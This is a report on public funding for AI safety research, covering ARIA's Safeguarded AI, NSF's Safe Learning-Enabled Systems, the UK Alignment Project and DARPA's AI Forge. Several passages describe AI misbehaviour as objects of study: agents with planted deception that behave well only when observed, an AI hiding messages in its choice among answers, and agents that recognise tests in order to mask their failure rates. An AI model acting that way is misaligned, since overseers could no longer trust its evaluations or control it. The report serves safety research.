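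TrojAI's evaluators tried something similar on a small scale. They gave agents in a simple simulation an incentive to behave well only while an observer was present. None of the agents learned this deception from the incentive alone, but the evaluators could easily plant it. They could have used such agents in a scored round, though a detector that finds planted deception might miss deception that develops in other ways.

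Whether officials considered a problem real probably mattered more than whether they could score it. In 2019 it was easy to demonstrate that an image classifier could be fooled, and intelligence agencies were already used to worrying about sabotage by suppliers. Misaligned goals seemed much more remote, and the managers of DARPA's explainability program still saw them that way in 2021.

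## Britain's Safeguarded AI program

In 2024 Britain's new Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI program, partly out of concern that advanced AI could escape human control, a danger that DARPA's explainability managers had considered remote. ARIA committed £59 million over four years, according to its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). It wanted to give AI systems the kind of safety assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

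Parliament created ARIA by statute, and the science department funds it (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*). The government backed it with £800 million (Computer Weekly, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency gets CEO and chairman*). ARIA follows DARPA's model, in which a single program director designs each program and can change its course. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed Safeguarded AI.

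In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that the usual safety tests cannot provide enough confidence. Evaluators can ask a model a fixed set of questions, or have skilled people try to provoke it into unsafe behavior. Either method can reveal a problem, but finding none is little evidence that the model would respond safely to questions nobody asked. He wanted a proof of safety that would cover every plausible situation.

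### The original plan

The plan had three main parts, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. In ARIA's version, the work would go as follows:

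1. Experts use AI models to help them write the world model, and people review every change, as programmers review code.
2. The people affected discuss which risks they will accept, and AI helps turn their decisions into a formal specification.
3. Developers train an AI system for the task in a way that makes its behavior easier to verify.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.
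5. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the developers deploy the system only if the proof is valid.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". It relies on the fact that a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. People have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI that finds the proof, because a false proof would fail the check.

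One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

### A power grid example

One of the uses ARIA had in mind for Safeguarded AI was balancing electricity grids. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when people use more power than generators supply. Britain spent £7 billion on balancing in 2022/3, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

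Suppose a controller must keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Let x be the difference from 50 at a given second. A very simple world model is

next x = x + u + d

where u is the controller's correction, for example from batteries, and d is the disturbance from changes in supply and demand. The model doesn't predict d. It only assumes that d is always between −0.1 and 0.1. The specification is that x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

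The AI searching for a proof might find that the controller always keeps x in a narrower band, from −0.4 to 0.4. To prove this, it has to establish two facts:

- The grid starts inside the band.
- From any point in the band, the controller's correction brings x + u to between −0.3 and 0.3.

The disturbance can then move x by at most another 0.1, so x is still inside the band a second later. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so the frequency never leaves the permitted range.

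If the controller is a neural network, the second fact is a claim about that network, and verifying it runs into the same scaling problems that limited Assured Autonomy. This is one reason Dalrymple wanted to train controllers to be verifiable.

### The objection that the world model may be wrong

If a power station fails and d is −0.3 when the controller has brought x + u to −0.3, the next x is −0.6 and the frequency drops to 49.4 hertz. The proof is valid, but its assumption about d is false in this case.

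Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, made this objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He told supporters of the approach that they hadn't solved the problem but had "just moved it around a bit", because they now had to show that the world model matched reality. He would rather they worked out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson gives an example from space exploration in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers formally verified that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

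Nora Ammann, who worked on the program with Dalrymple, argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be cautious without being exact. In the grid example, engineers could allow d to be anything from −0.3 to 0.3. The controller would then need enough battery power to correct by 0.3 each second, three times as much as before. Without that much, the proof search would fail, and the operator would learn about the shortage before relying on the system.

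Ammann suggests screening DNA by checking whether any protein it codes for could help a virus enter human cells, which would be much easier than simulating a whole body. She acknowledges that this cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Her second answer is to monitor the system in use. If the monitor detects a disturbance larger than the model allows, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over, as in run-time assurance for aircraft. In a comment on her article, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right that "guarantee" is too strong, but a proof that depends on an assumption is still useful, and it is more useful if a monitor can detect when the assumption fails.

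Engineers can also include doubt about the model in the result. Dalrymple and Skalse's group consider a model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A system proved safe for n steps will then actually be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million per second, this probability is 99.6 percent for an hour but only about 92 percent for a day. Ammann therefore suggests proving safety over short periods and renewing the proof. But ε is hard to know. It cannot be proved, so engineers have to estimate it from experience, the kind of evidence the program was meant to improve on.

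Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI would need an accurate model of the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI can become dangerous in this way, accurate world models must be possible. However, the gatekeeper plan requires a model that people can audit, and an AI's model could be in a form that no person can read.

These replies work fairly well for power grids, where engineers understand the physics and can measure past disturbances, but much less well for general-purpose AI. Ammann herself doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because their safety is so hard to specify. Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters cite narrow, well-understood uses to defend the approach's feasibility, but cite the dangers of powerful AI to defend its importance.

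Ammann argues that people could keep a powerful AI contained and still use it for many narrow tasks. Such an AI might try to hide a message or a plan in its choice among several correct answers. To prevent this, she proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it. Many practical problems have more than one good answer, so for those she would accept a limit on how much choice the AI has instead.

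### How ARIA divided the work

Dalrymple planned three technical areas, each meant to refute a common reason for dismissing the idea. The table lists the sums that ARIA announced for particular stages, including those in its *Funding opportunities*.

| Technical area | Objection it was meant to refute | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, originally called "scaffolding" | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | £3.5 million for the first call, on theory |
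| Machine learning | AI that meets such a specification could not compete economically | £1 million for up to five teams to write proposals, then £18 million for one group |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | Small first-phase projects, then two to four full teams |

The theory researchers had to define languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects, many of them in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. ARIA wanted a single definition of the languages from these researchers, about as long as a dissertation. Other teams would build the software and its user interface, and social scientists would study how groups should decide which risks to accept.

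The machine learning award was the largest single commitment, at almost a third of the budget. The winner would adapt leading AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers. ARIA wanted a nonprofit with strong security, and Dalrymple expected much of the research to stay secret, because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work for a harmful one.

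Dalrymple's largest ambition for the program was to get competing countries and companies to agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. He thought they would keep racing to build unconstrained AI as long as the safe route looked slow and unprofitable. He roughly estimated that people expected the safe route to take 30 years and deliver 3 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. If a successful program could change those expectations to about 13 years and 6 percent, he calculated, such an agreement would become rational for the competitors. The calculation rests on a simplified model of their choices, so it is better evidence of what he hoped for than of what they would do.

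### The change of November 2025

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon acquire many of the skills he had planned to fund, and that he would probably reject all the applicants. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive, Ilan Gur, agreed.

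Joshua Elliott had faced a similar problem at DARPA, but only after funding years of work that a language model then replaced. Dalrymple acted before ARIA awarded the £18 million.

ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of applications, which would have covered physical systems such as power grids. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than giving the public access to a general-purpose chatbot. This goal made most sense if companies might withhold their most dangerous models, a hypothesis that rapid progress had proved false, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

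The applications money went to cybersecurity instead. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent data over dedicated wires but now use the internet, and AI was making sophisticated attacks easier. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect these connections. HACMS, DARPA's program on hack-resistant vehicles, had already shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers, and AI might make the proofs much less work. The method also suits software better than power grids because software's rules are written down, though the world model still has to describe the attacker and the hardware correctly.

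Ammann took over as program director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In May, Ammann's revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis confirmed that the £18 million would go to the tools. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would focus on making society more resilient.

The tools are now meant for large groups of AI agents that write and check proofs in parallel. One goal is a database that can require a valid proof before it accepts a new entry. Another is an interface that helps people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases in a specification. The interface matters more as proofs get easier to produce, because most of the remaining mistakes will be in what people asked the AI to prove.

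### Results so far

The program is due to finish at the end of 2027, and most of its results are still preparatory. In September 2026, 11 of the first 18 theory projects on ARIA's list were active and 7 were closed, though a project may close because its work is done.

The company HASH led an early application project on medicine supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their supply processes and began working with industrial partners. This work is useful groundwork, but it isn't yet the working system with a safety guarantee that Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate.

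ARIA has changed how it funds the cybersecurity work. In December 2026 it was accepting proposals continuously and reviewing them every quarter, according to its funding page. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of hackers will attack each verified system. The program had about a year left, and ARIA had not announced the winners of its earlier cybersecurity call.

### Kathleen Fisher's appointment

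ARIA named Kathleen Fisher as its next chief executive on November 19, 2025, nine days before it published Dalrymple's explanation. She had started HACMS and later ran the DARPA office responsible for information technology, which had more than 50 programs and a $500 million portfolio, according to ARIA. She took over in February 2026.

Her background fits the new direction closely, but she did not decide to cancel the machine learning award; Gur approved the cancellation while he was still in charge. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) predicted that her appointment would raise questions about a shift toward defense research. Safeguarded AI has moved toward defense in the sense of protecting systems from attack, though the examples Dalrymple gave were mostly civilian.

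### Good management or a program overtaken by events

AI's record with formal proofs supports Dalrymple's forecast. When Ammann answered the critics, AI's success rate on one standard formal-proof test had recently risen from 26 to 63 percent. Her revised thesis cites later work, including a November 2025 paper in *Nature* on AI that does formal mathematics at olympiad level. It also cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, rebuilt a 16,000-line biology software toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. A small British team with £18 million would have had little chance of keeping up with this progress.

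But a problem in formal mathematics comes with a precise statement of what has to be proved, while nobody has an agreed mathematical statement of what makes a hospital's medicine supply safe. The cancelled award would also have paid for AI that helps experts write such specifications, and success in mathematics is weaker evidence that ordinary models will do this well. ARIA's decision to spend more on tools for writing and reviewing specifications partly fills the gap.

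ARIA therefore managed the money well, but AI progress overtook the program's original purpose. Dalrymple had wanted to change how people deploy powerful AI. The revised program mainly helps them defend software against attacks, including attacks by AI. In the discussion of Ammann's article, one reader objected that better software security "is not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that a safe model is little help if a hostile government can steal it. Security is part of safety, but a verified firewall doesn't make AI models more likely to do what people intend. ARIA supports work on that problem separately, through the Alignment Project.

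The change also makes it less certain that ARIA is funding work that would not otherwise happen. Investors put $2.2 million into Sequent, a London startup that uses AI to prove that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). &Truth raised $70 million for similar work (TrustList, *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*). &Truth's founders include Clark Barrett, a coauthor of the 2024 paper that set out the gatekeeper approach. Companies can sell verified code, so the case for public money is now stronger for shared languages, free tools and independent attacks on the finished systems.

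## Public grants for AI safety and alignment research

In 2023 NSF began funding AI safety in its usual way, by inviting researchers to propose their own projects. DARPA's managers and ARIA's program directors instead choose a problem and then look for teams to work on it. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, opened a larger fund called the Alignment Project. Both the NSF program and the Alignment Project combined public and private money. NSF's private money came from philanthropists, while the institute also accepted money from companies that build advanced AI.

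### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for making learning-enabled systems safe. These are systems with parts that learn from data, such as a car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. NSF planned to spend $20 million on about 18 projects, in two rounds with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. According to its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

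Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts advanced AI among its main concerns, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned budget. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it, was also a partner. Staff from both organizations could observe the review and read anonymized reviewer comments, but NSF made the awards, and nobody employed by either partner could take part in a proposal. The two partners probably had more influence earlier. NSF wrote that the program built on the "joint goals" of all three organizations, which suggests that the philanthropists had some say in what applicants could propose.

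NSF set unusually narrow limits on which safety projects it would fund. It excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate, so researchers could not relabel capability work as safety work. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, and DARPA and IARPA were already funding that research. The behaviors NSF wanted to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a fair description of misalignment.

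Besides intellectual merit and broader impacts, the call required reviewers to judge each project's safety plan and how the team would test it. NSF returned any proposal that left these out.

### Safety evidence for a whole system

Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for the entire system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would check it. Good results for only one component did not meet this requirement.

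Suppose a car's camera software misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of images, and the car brakes too late if the software misses five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing any particular five is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. But if low sun causes the misses, it will probably spoil all five images, and the chance is closer to one in 100. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether the car is safe.

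NSF accepted that it might be impossible to prove a learned component safe for every possible input, so it let teams rely on systematic tests in "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" conditions instead. Teams with larger projects also had to run experiments on an actual system.

### The first awards and the end of the program

The National Science Foundation (NSF) spent $10.9 million on 11 projects in the first round, slightly more than it had planned. Only two of the project descriptions in its announcement, *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*, are clearly about generative AI. Many of the others concern robots, vehicles or power systems.

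The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina proposed a system called "Data-enabled Simplex". Simplex is a form of run-time assurance that uses a simple, trusted controller as a backup. Engineers can determine when to switch to the backup by calculating a "tube" that contains every path the vehicle might take over the next few seconds. If an obstacle lies inside the tube, the backup takes over. The calculation depends on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which may be wrong on an icy road. The team wanted the system to learn from data to adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles.

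Researchers at Harvard University planned to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behavior, along with checks and fail-safes. As with other attempts to prove things about chatbots, the main difficulty is specifying the intended behavior.

These descriptions are of planned work, some of which is still under way. One award, for assessing safety with small self-driving cars, runs until July 2027, according to GrantEngine, which republishes federal grant records. NSF said it would consider the program a success if developers of future systems could explain, with rigorous evidence, why a system was safe to deploy. That is a sensible goal, but it would be hard to tell how much any one grant had contributed to it. The program also had no common test like those for speech recognition, so nobody can rank the projects by their results.

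In February 2025 the researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania. Most came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computers that run physical machines, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), so the organizers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. NSF's demand for a precise statement of safety probably contributed to this imbalance, because it favored research on vehicles over research on chatbots.

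The workshop's participants argued that government should fund a new program of academic research on AI safety. Companies give safety less priority, they said, because it is hard to make money from it. The participants stood to benefit from such a program, but their argument is plausible for methods that any company could copy. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had planned rounds of *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* only for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and its page now lists the program as archived. NSF has since joined DARPA in AI Forge.

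### The Alignment Project's agenda

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its first backers included Canadian research bodies, two British public funders, charities, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in Amazon computing credits. Private investors would also fund startups working on alignment.

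The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions, and applicants could address either. The first was how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to. For example, a developer might have a second model inspect everything an AI agent does. The second was how to design systems that don't try in the first place, perhaps by changing how an agent learns its goals.

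The institute organized the agenda by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most experimental, and told readers to go straight to their own field. It wanted people who had never worked on alignment to recognize a problem they could solve. A cryptographer, for instance, already knows how to check an answer from someone who may be lying. Researchers could also propose projects outside the listed topics.

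The Alignment Project was much broader than NSF's program. A mathematician could apply without a working system to test or a safety guarantee to offer. This allowed for early ideas but made it harder to define a successful project.

### Three of the projects

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winners.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its information. Interpretability researchers have found, however, that readable reasoning is not always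 a complete account of what a model is doing. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design to AI. Mechanism design is the study of rules that give people a reason to behave as the designer wants. For example, an auctioneer can choose rules under which honest bidding is each buyer's best strategy. AI gives the designer an extra option because developers can control what a system remembers, which they can't do with a human witness. They could ask a model the same question twice, erase its memory in between and see whether the answers agree.

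At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Many settings of a model's parameters can produce equally few errors, and researchers can't easily tell in advance which one they will get. Ordinary training is a little like a ball that loses energy to friction and stops in whatever valley it reaches. Silverstein's method, Energy Conserving Descent, removes the friction, and the places the ball visits follow a known probability distribution. The researchers want to find out whether the method works at a useful scale and can steer training toward aligned models. Even if it does, someone will still have to identify which models are aligned.

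### How far the money went

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote online that about 100 were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. By February 2026, another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, had brought the total to £27 million. The institute chose 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

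At most 7.5 percent of applicants won grants. The institute rejected most applicants at the first stage, leaving 101. It then helped the remaining teams improve their plans and budgets, and 59 percent of them won grants.

The table compares this round with NSF's first. It uses OpenAI's exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound and assumes a full-time researcher costs $200,000 (about £150,000) a year, including overheads.

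| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $10.9 million | £27 million ($36 million) |
| Projects | 11 | 60 |
| Average per project | $990,000 | £450,000 ($600,000) |
| Researcher-years in total | 55 | 180 |
| Researcher-years per project | 5 | 3 |

An average Alignment Project grant could therefore support one person for three years or three people for one year. All 60 grants together could support about 90 people for two years. Graduate students cost less than this estimate assumes, so the number of people may be higher, but computing bills would reduce it. If the £27 million includes all of Amazon's credits, the average grant falls to about £367,000 in cash.

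### Money from AI companies

OpenAI contributed 21 percent of the fund and almost half of the money added after the launch. Microsoft joined at the same time, but the government did not say how much Microsoft gave.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the company's own staff are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders can work on theory and on unusual ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Their work would be especially valuable if companies' current methods stop working on more capable systems.

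The awards support this argument. An AI company might never have asked Bergemann and Morris to study memory design. OpenAI also joined after the institute had reviewed the applications, and said its money would pay for more of the projects already under consideration without affecting how the institute chose them. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. Since Irving had more good proposals than he could afford, most of those projects would probably not have received a grant from this fund without OpenAI's money.

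But a donor can influence a fund without interfering in any decision. An institute that hopes for another contribution has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass the companies. The agenda is almost entirely about technical fixes, and a study of whether companies keep their safety promises would not fit easily under either of its main questions. The agenda also refers applicants to lists of research problems from Google DeepMind and Anthropic for ideas. The AI Security Institute lists a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind among its advisers.

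None of this shows that a company changed the agenda. People at these companies know a lot about alignment, which is a technical problem. Applicants had already used the agenda before OpenAI joined, so OpenAI could hardly have shaped it, but Anthropic and Amazon had been backers since the launch.

A company could do far more damage to the institute by refusing to share its models than by withdrawing a few million pounds in grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models before release. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days to restore access.

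Other critics worry about scale or national independence. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, asks whether spending on safety can keep up with the industry's growth. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) raises the question of digital sovereignty, or how far Britain should rely on foreign technology companies.

Philanthropy would not entirely solve the problem. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next large increase in charitable funding for AI safety depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. Donors who become rich this way may be more independent than the companies, but they will have less to give if the companies do badly.

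### The missing second round

In February 2026 the government and the AI Security Institute said that a second round of grants would open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The loss of senior staff may have contributed. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research. The first round had also been a lot of work, since Irving and the alignment team reviewed the applications and the institute offered researchers expert help throughout their projects.

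Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should not become a research funder, because doing so might overstretch its technical staff, who are its most important asset. They have a point, but UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, already backs the Alignment Project and could run the competition, asking the institute's experts only for scientific advice.

Stopping after one round of grants is a particular problem for a fund that recruits people from other fields. An economist may spend two years on alignment and then go back to economics if there is no further grant to apply for.

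Andy Burnham's government, which followed Keir Starmer's, has continued to support the institute. In October 2026 it announced about £600 million for AI security, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The institute will receive an extra £120 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Ministers say in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that this will pay for testing, research and technical standards. The institute could spend some of it on alignment grants, but the announcement doesn't commit it to doing so.

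The largest share, £165 million, will go toward protection against biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered that effort up to £200 million in credits for their models, about seven times the Alignment Project's total funding. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. They are also useful mainly for research that uses those models, whereas a cash grant can pay a mathematician who doesn't need them.

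### Other public funds

Canada has supported the Alignment Project since its launch through its own AI safety institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and Australia's AI safety institute joined in February 2026. By pooling their money, smaller countries can support alignment research without building their own review systems. Britain's AI Security Institute also has smaller funds, which its *Grants* describes. The institute chose 20 projects on AI's risks to society, including its effects on financial markets, hospitals and power grids. Its Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the grant, and the institute normally pays recipients monthly in arrears after they report on their milestones.

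## AI Forge, the American program begun in 2026

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan. One sentence in it called for a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA was to work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models.

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to decide what the program should study. Eight leading AI companies took part, along with the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. On June 1 DARPA and NSF launched the program as AI Forge and published 15 research challenges, five in each of the three areas. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that sets out the challenges, also credits conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. Its list of workshop participants does not include university researchers,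 who will do the work.

The program's control area aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and stay under human control as they become more capable. The third area, robustness, continues work that GARD and TrojAI began.

### How the program works

AI Forge has a DARPA program manager, Matthew Marge, but a governing council chooses the projects, which last up to a year. DARPA calls it a forum in which universities, AI companies and government agencies are supposed to fund and guide the research together.

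Riverside Research, a nonprofit that works mainly for defense and intelligence agencies, runs the forum's daily business. *About AI Forge*, on the website that the software company GovSignals operates for the program, describes the process. Riverside Research sends out each call for proposals, and a university may submit one proposal of up to five pages, on one challenge. The council invites some of the teams to a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates their contracts. After a year, the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

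These rules allow quick decisions, but a university with strong groups in both interpretability and security has to choose between them. Lead researchers also have to be American citizens or permanent residents, so a professor on a work visa can join a team but can't lead one.

For many universities, the main attraction is probably access to large models and computing. Marge argued in DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that research needing both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work is "difficult to pursue in either environment alone", meaning a company or a university. In the first round, teams work through cloud services and estimate how much computing or how many model credits they need. Credits normally let researchers see only the outputs of a company's model, which isn't enough to study its internal workings. Teams could instead study models with public parameters,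 but their findings might not hold for the strongest models.

DARPA wants teams to share what they build, preferably under permissive open-source licenses. But some of the work on control could be misused, and David Dalrymple expected to keep much of Safeguarded AI's research secret for that reason.

### Finding what causes a model's decisions

Many interpretability methods show what correlates with a model's decision, but not what causes it. The first challenge is to develop methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress.

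Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 photographs of muddy army trucks, and a group of neurons that seems to respond to mud is active in nearly all of them. The neurons may have nothing to do with the decision. Researchers can check by switching them off and running the same photographs again. If the model still flags 80 trucks, it didn't need those neurons. If it flags only 30, the effect of switching them off is

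80% − 30% = 50 percentage points

The researchers can then predict that the model will flag only about 30 of 100 clean trucks, and an analyst can test this on new photographs before relying on the model. If it flags 70 instead, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The neurons may respond to something besides mud, or switching them off may have disrupted the rest of the network.

In its earlier Explainable AI program, DARPA judged explanations mainly by their effect on users, but researchers can test a causal explanation on the model itself, as they have done for small mechanisms such as induction heads. DARPA now wants methods robust enough for operators to use in "mission-critical settings", and it wants to know how a model's underlying logic shifts during operation.

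That is a lot to expect from projects lasting a year. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain entire models, even though they have more money and better access. A team that tried to explain one important kind of decision in one model would have a better chance. DARPA also suggests using the same tools to extract new scientific concepts from models trained on scientific data, which is closer to capability work.

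### Tests that predict behavior in use

Another challenge, in the control area, concerns AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. DARPA argues that today's benchmarks don't credibly predict how agents will perform in the real world. The tests leave out the complexity of real operations, and capable agents can learn to recognize when they are being tested.

DARPA wants evaluators to interfere with an agent's work and see what happens. Imagine two agents that each fail 2 percent of ordinary tasks. Evaluators then cut the network connection halfway through. The first agent usually stops and asks for help, and fails 4 percent of the interrupted tasks. The second improvises and fails 40 percent. If the connection drops in one task out of ten, their expected failure rates in use are

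first agent: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2%

second agent: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

An ordinary benchmark would have given the two agents the same score. But the forecast's accuracy depends on the estimate that one connection in ten will drop, and an enemy who knew about the second agent's weakness would cut the connection every time. David Parnas raised much the same problem about missile defense in 1985.

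An agent that recognizes tests is harder to deal with. If it really fails at a rate f, but behaves perfectly in the share q of tests that it recognizes, evaluators will measure

f × (1 − q)

If an agent recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves well on those, a true failure rate of 5 percent looks like 0.5 percent. Running more tests of the same kind won't help, because they all have the same bias. DARPA proposes benchmarks that keep changing to stay ahead of the agents. Interpretability could also help. Researchers have used it to find signs inside Claude Opus 4.6 that the model believed it was being tested.

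DARPA also wants estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, which are hard to see in average scores. By the arithmetic used for driverless cars, evaluators would need about 30,000 ordinary tasks without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. They can find failures sooner by deliberately creating dangerous conditions, but then they have to estimate how often those conditions occur in practice.

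The best way to check any of these tests would be to compare its predictions with how agents later behave in service. That may be difficult within AI Forge. Its projects must qualify as fundamental research, so teams may not get records of how agents fail on sensitive military work. A year also leaves little time to collect such records.

DARPA's report calls for rigorous benchmarks but sets no numerical target for either challenge. Until the program has benchmarks, the council will have to judge the teams largely by their final demonstrations. These could discourage experimental work, as demonstrations did on the Autonomous Land Vehicle.

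### Whether companies neglect these problems

DARPA justifies the spending by arguing that the challenges "lack immediate commercial payoff" and that private industry therefore leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". The report contains no figures on what companies spend.

The claim is hard to accept for interpretability and robustness in general. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams, and the startup Goodfire publishes research on the subject. Companies that sell agents also have a reason to stop malicious web pages from taking control of their products. Banks and hospitals would want reliable agents too, so the military is not the only potential buyer.

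The claim is more convincing for some items on the list. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several levels of classified information without leaking any of it. Companies also have little reason to fund tools that outsiders could use against them. For example, one of DARPA's challenges is to trace a failure through a long series of interactions, without seeing inside the model, so that operators can assign accountability. A customer could use such a tool to show that the model's developer was at fault.

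Total company spending would therefore not settle the matter. A company could spend heavily on interpretability and still produce nothing that a military certification officer can use, or it could keep its best methods private.

DARPA's plans suggest that some of the work has a commercial future, since the agency hopes to reduce the technical risk until AI companies find it worthwhile to invest. On its program page, DARPA tells companies that taking part will help them gain credibility in national security and draw on university talent. If the companies would have invested eventually, public money mostly makes the research happen earlier and in the open. That can still be worth paying for, especially while AI is improving quickly.

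Marge's argument about scale is stronger than the one about commercial payoff. University researchers have ideas they can't test without large models, and the companies that have those models have other priorities. On this view, access to the models matters more than the grants, and most of that access depends on the companies.

### Reliability for military missions

DARPA's report rarely uses the language of AI safety. It describes systems that are reliable, secure and "resilient by design", and its conclusion refers to future AI whose performance is "reliable and aligned with our national security interests". The program's central hypothesis is that this research can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director at NSF, said in NSF's announcement that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities", whereas NSF's earlier safety program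 had tried to exclude capability work.

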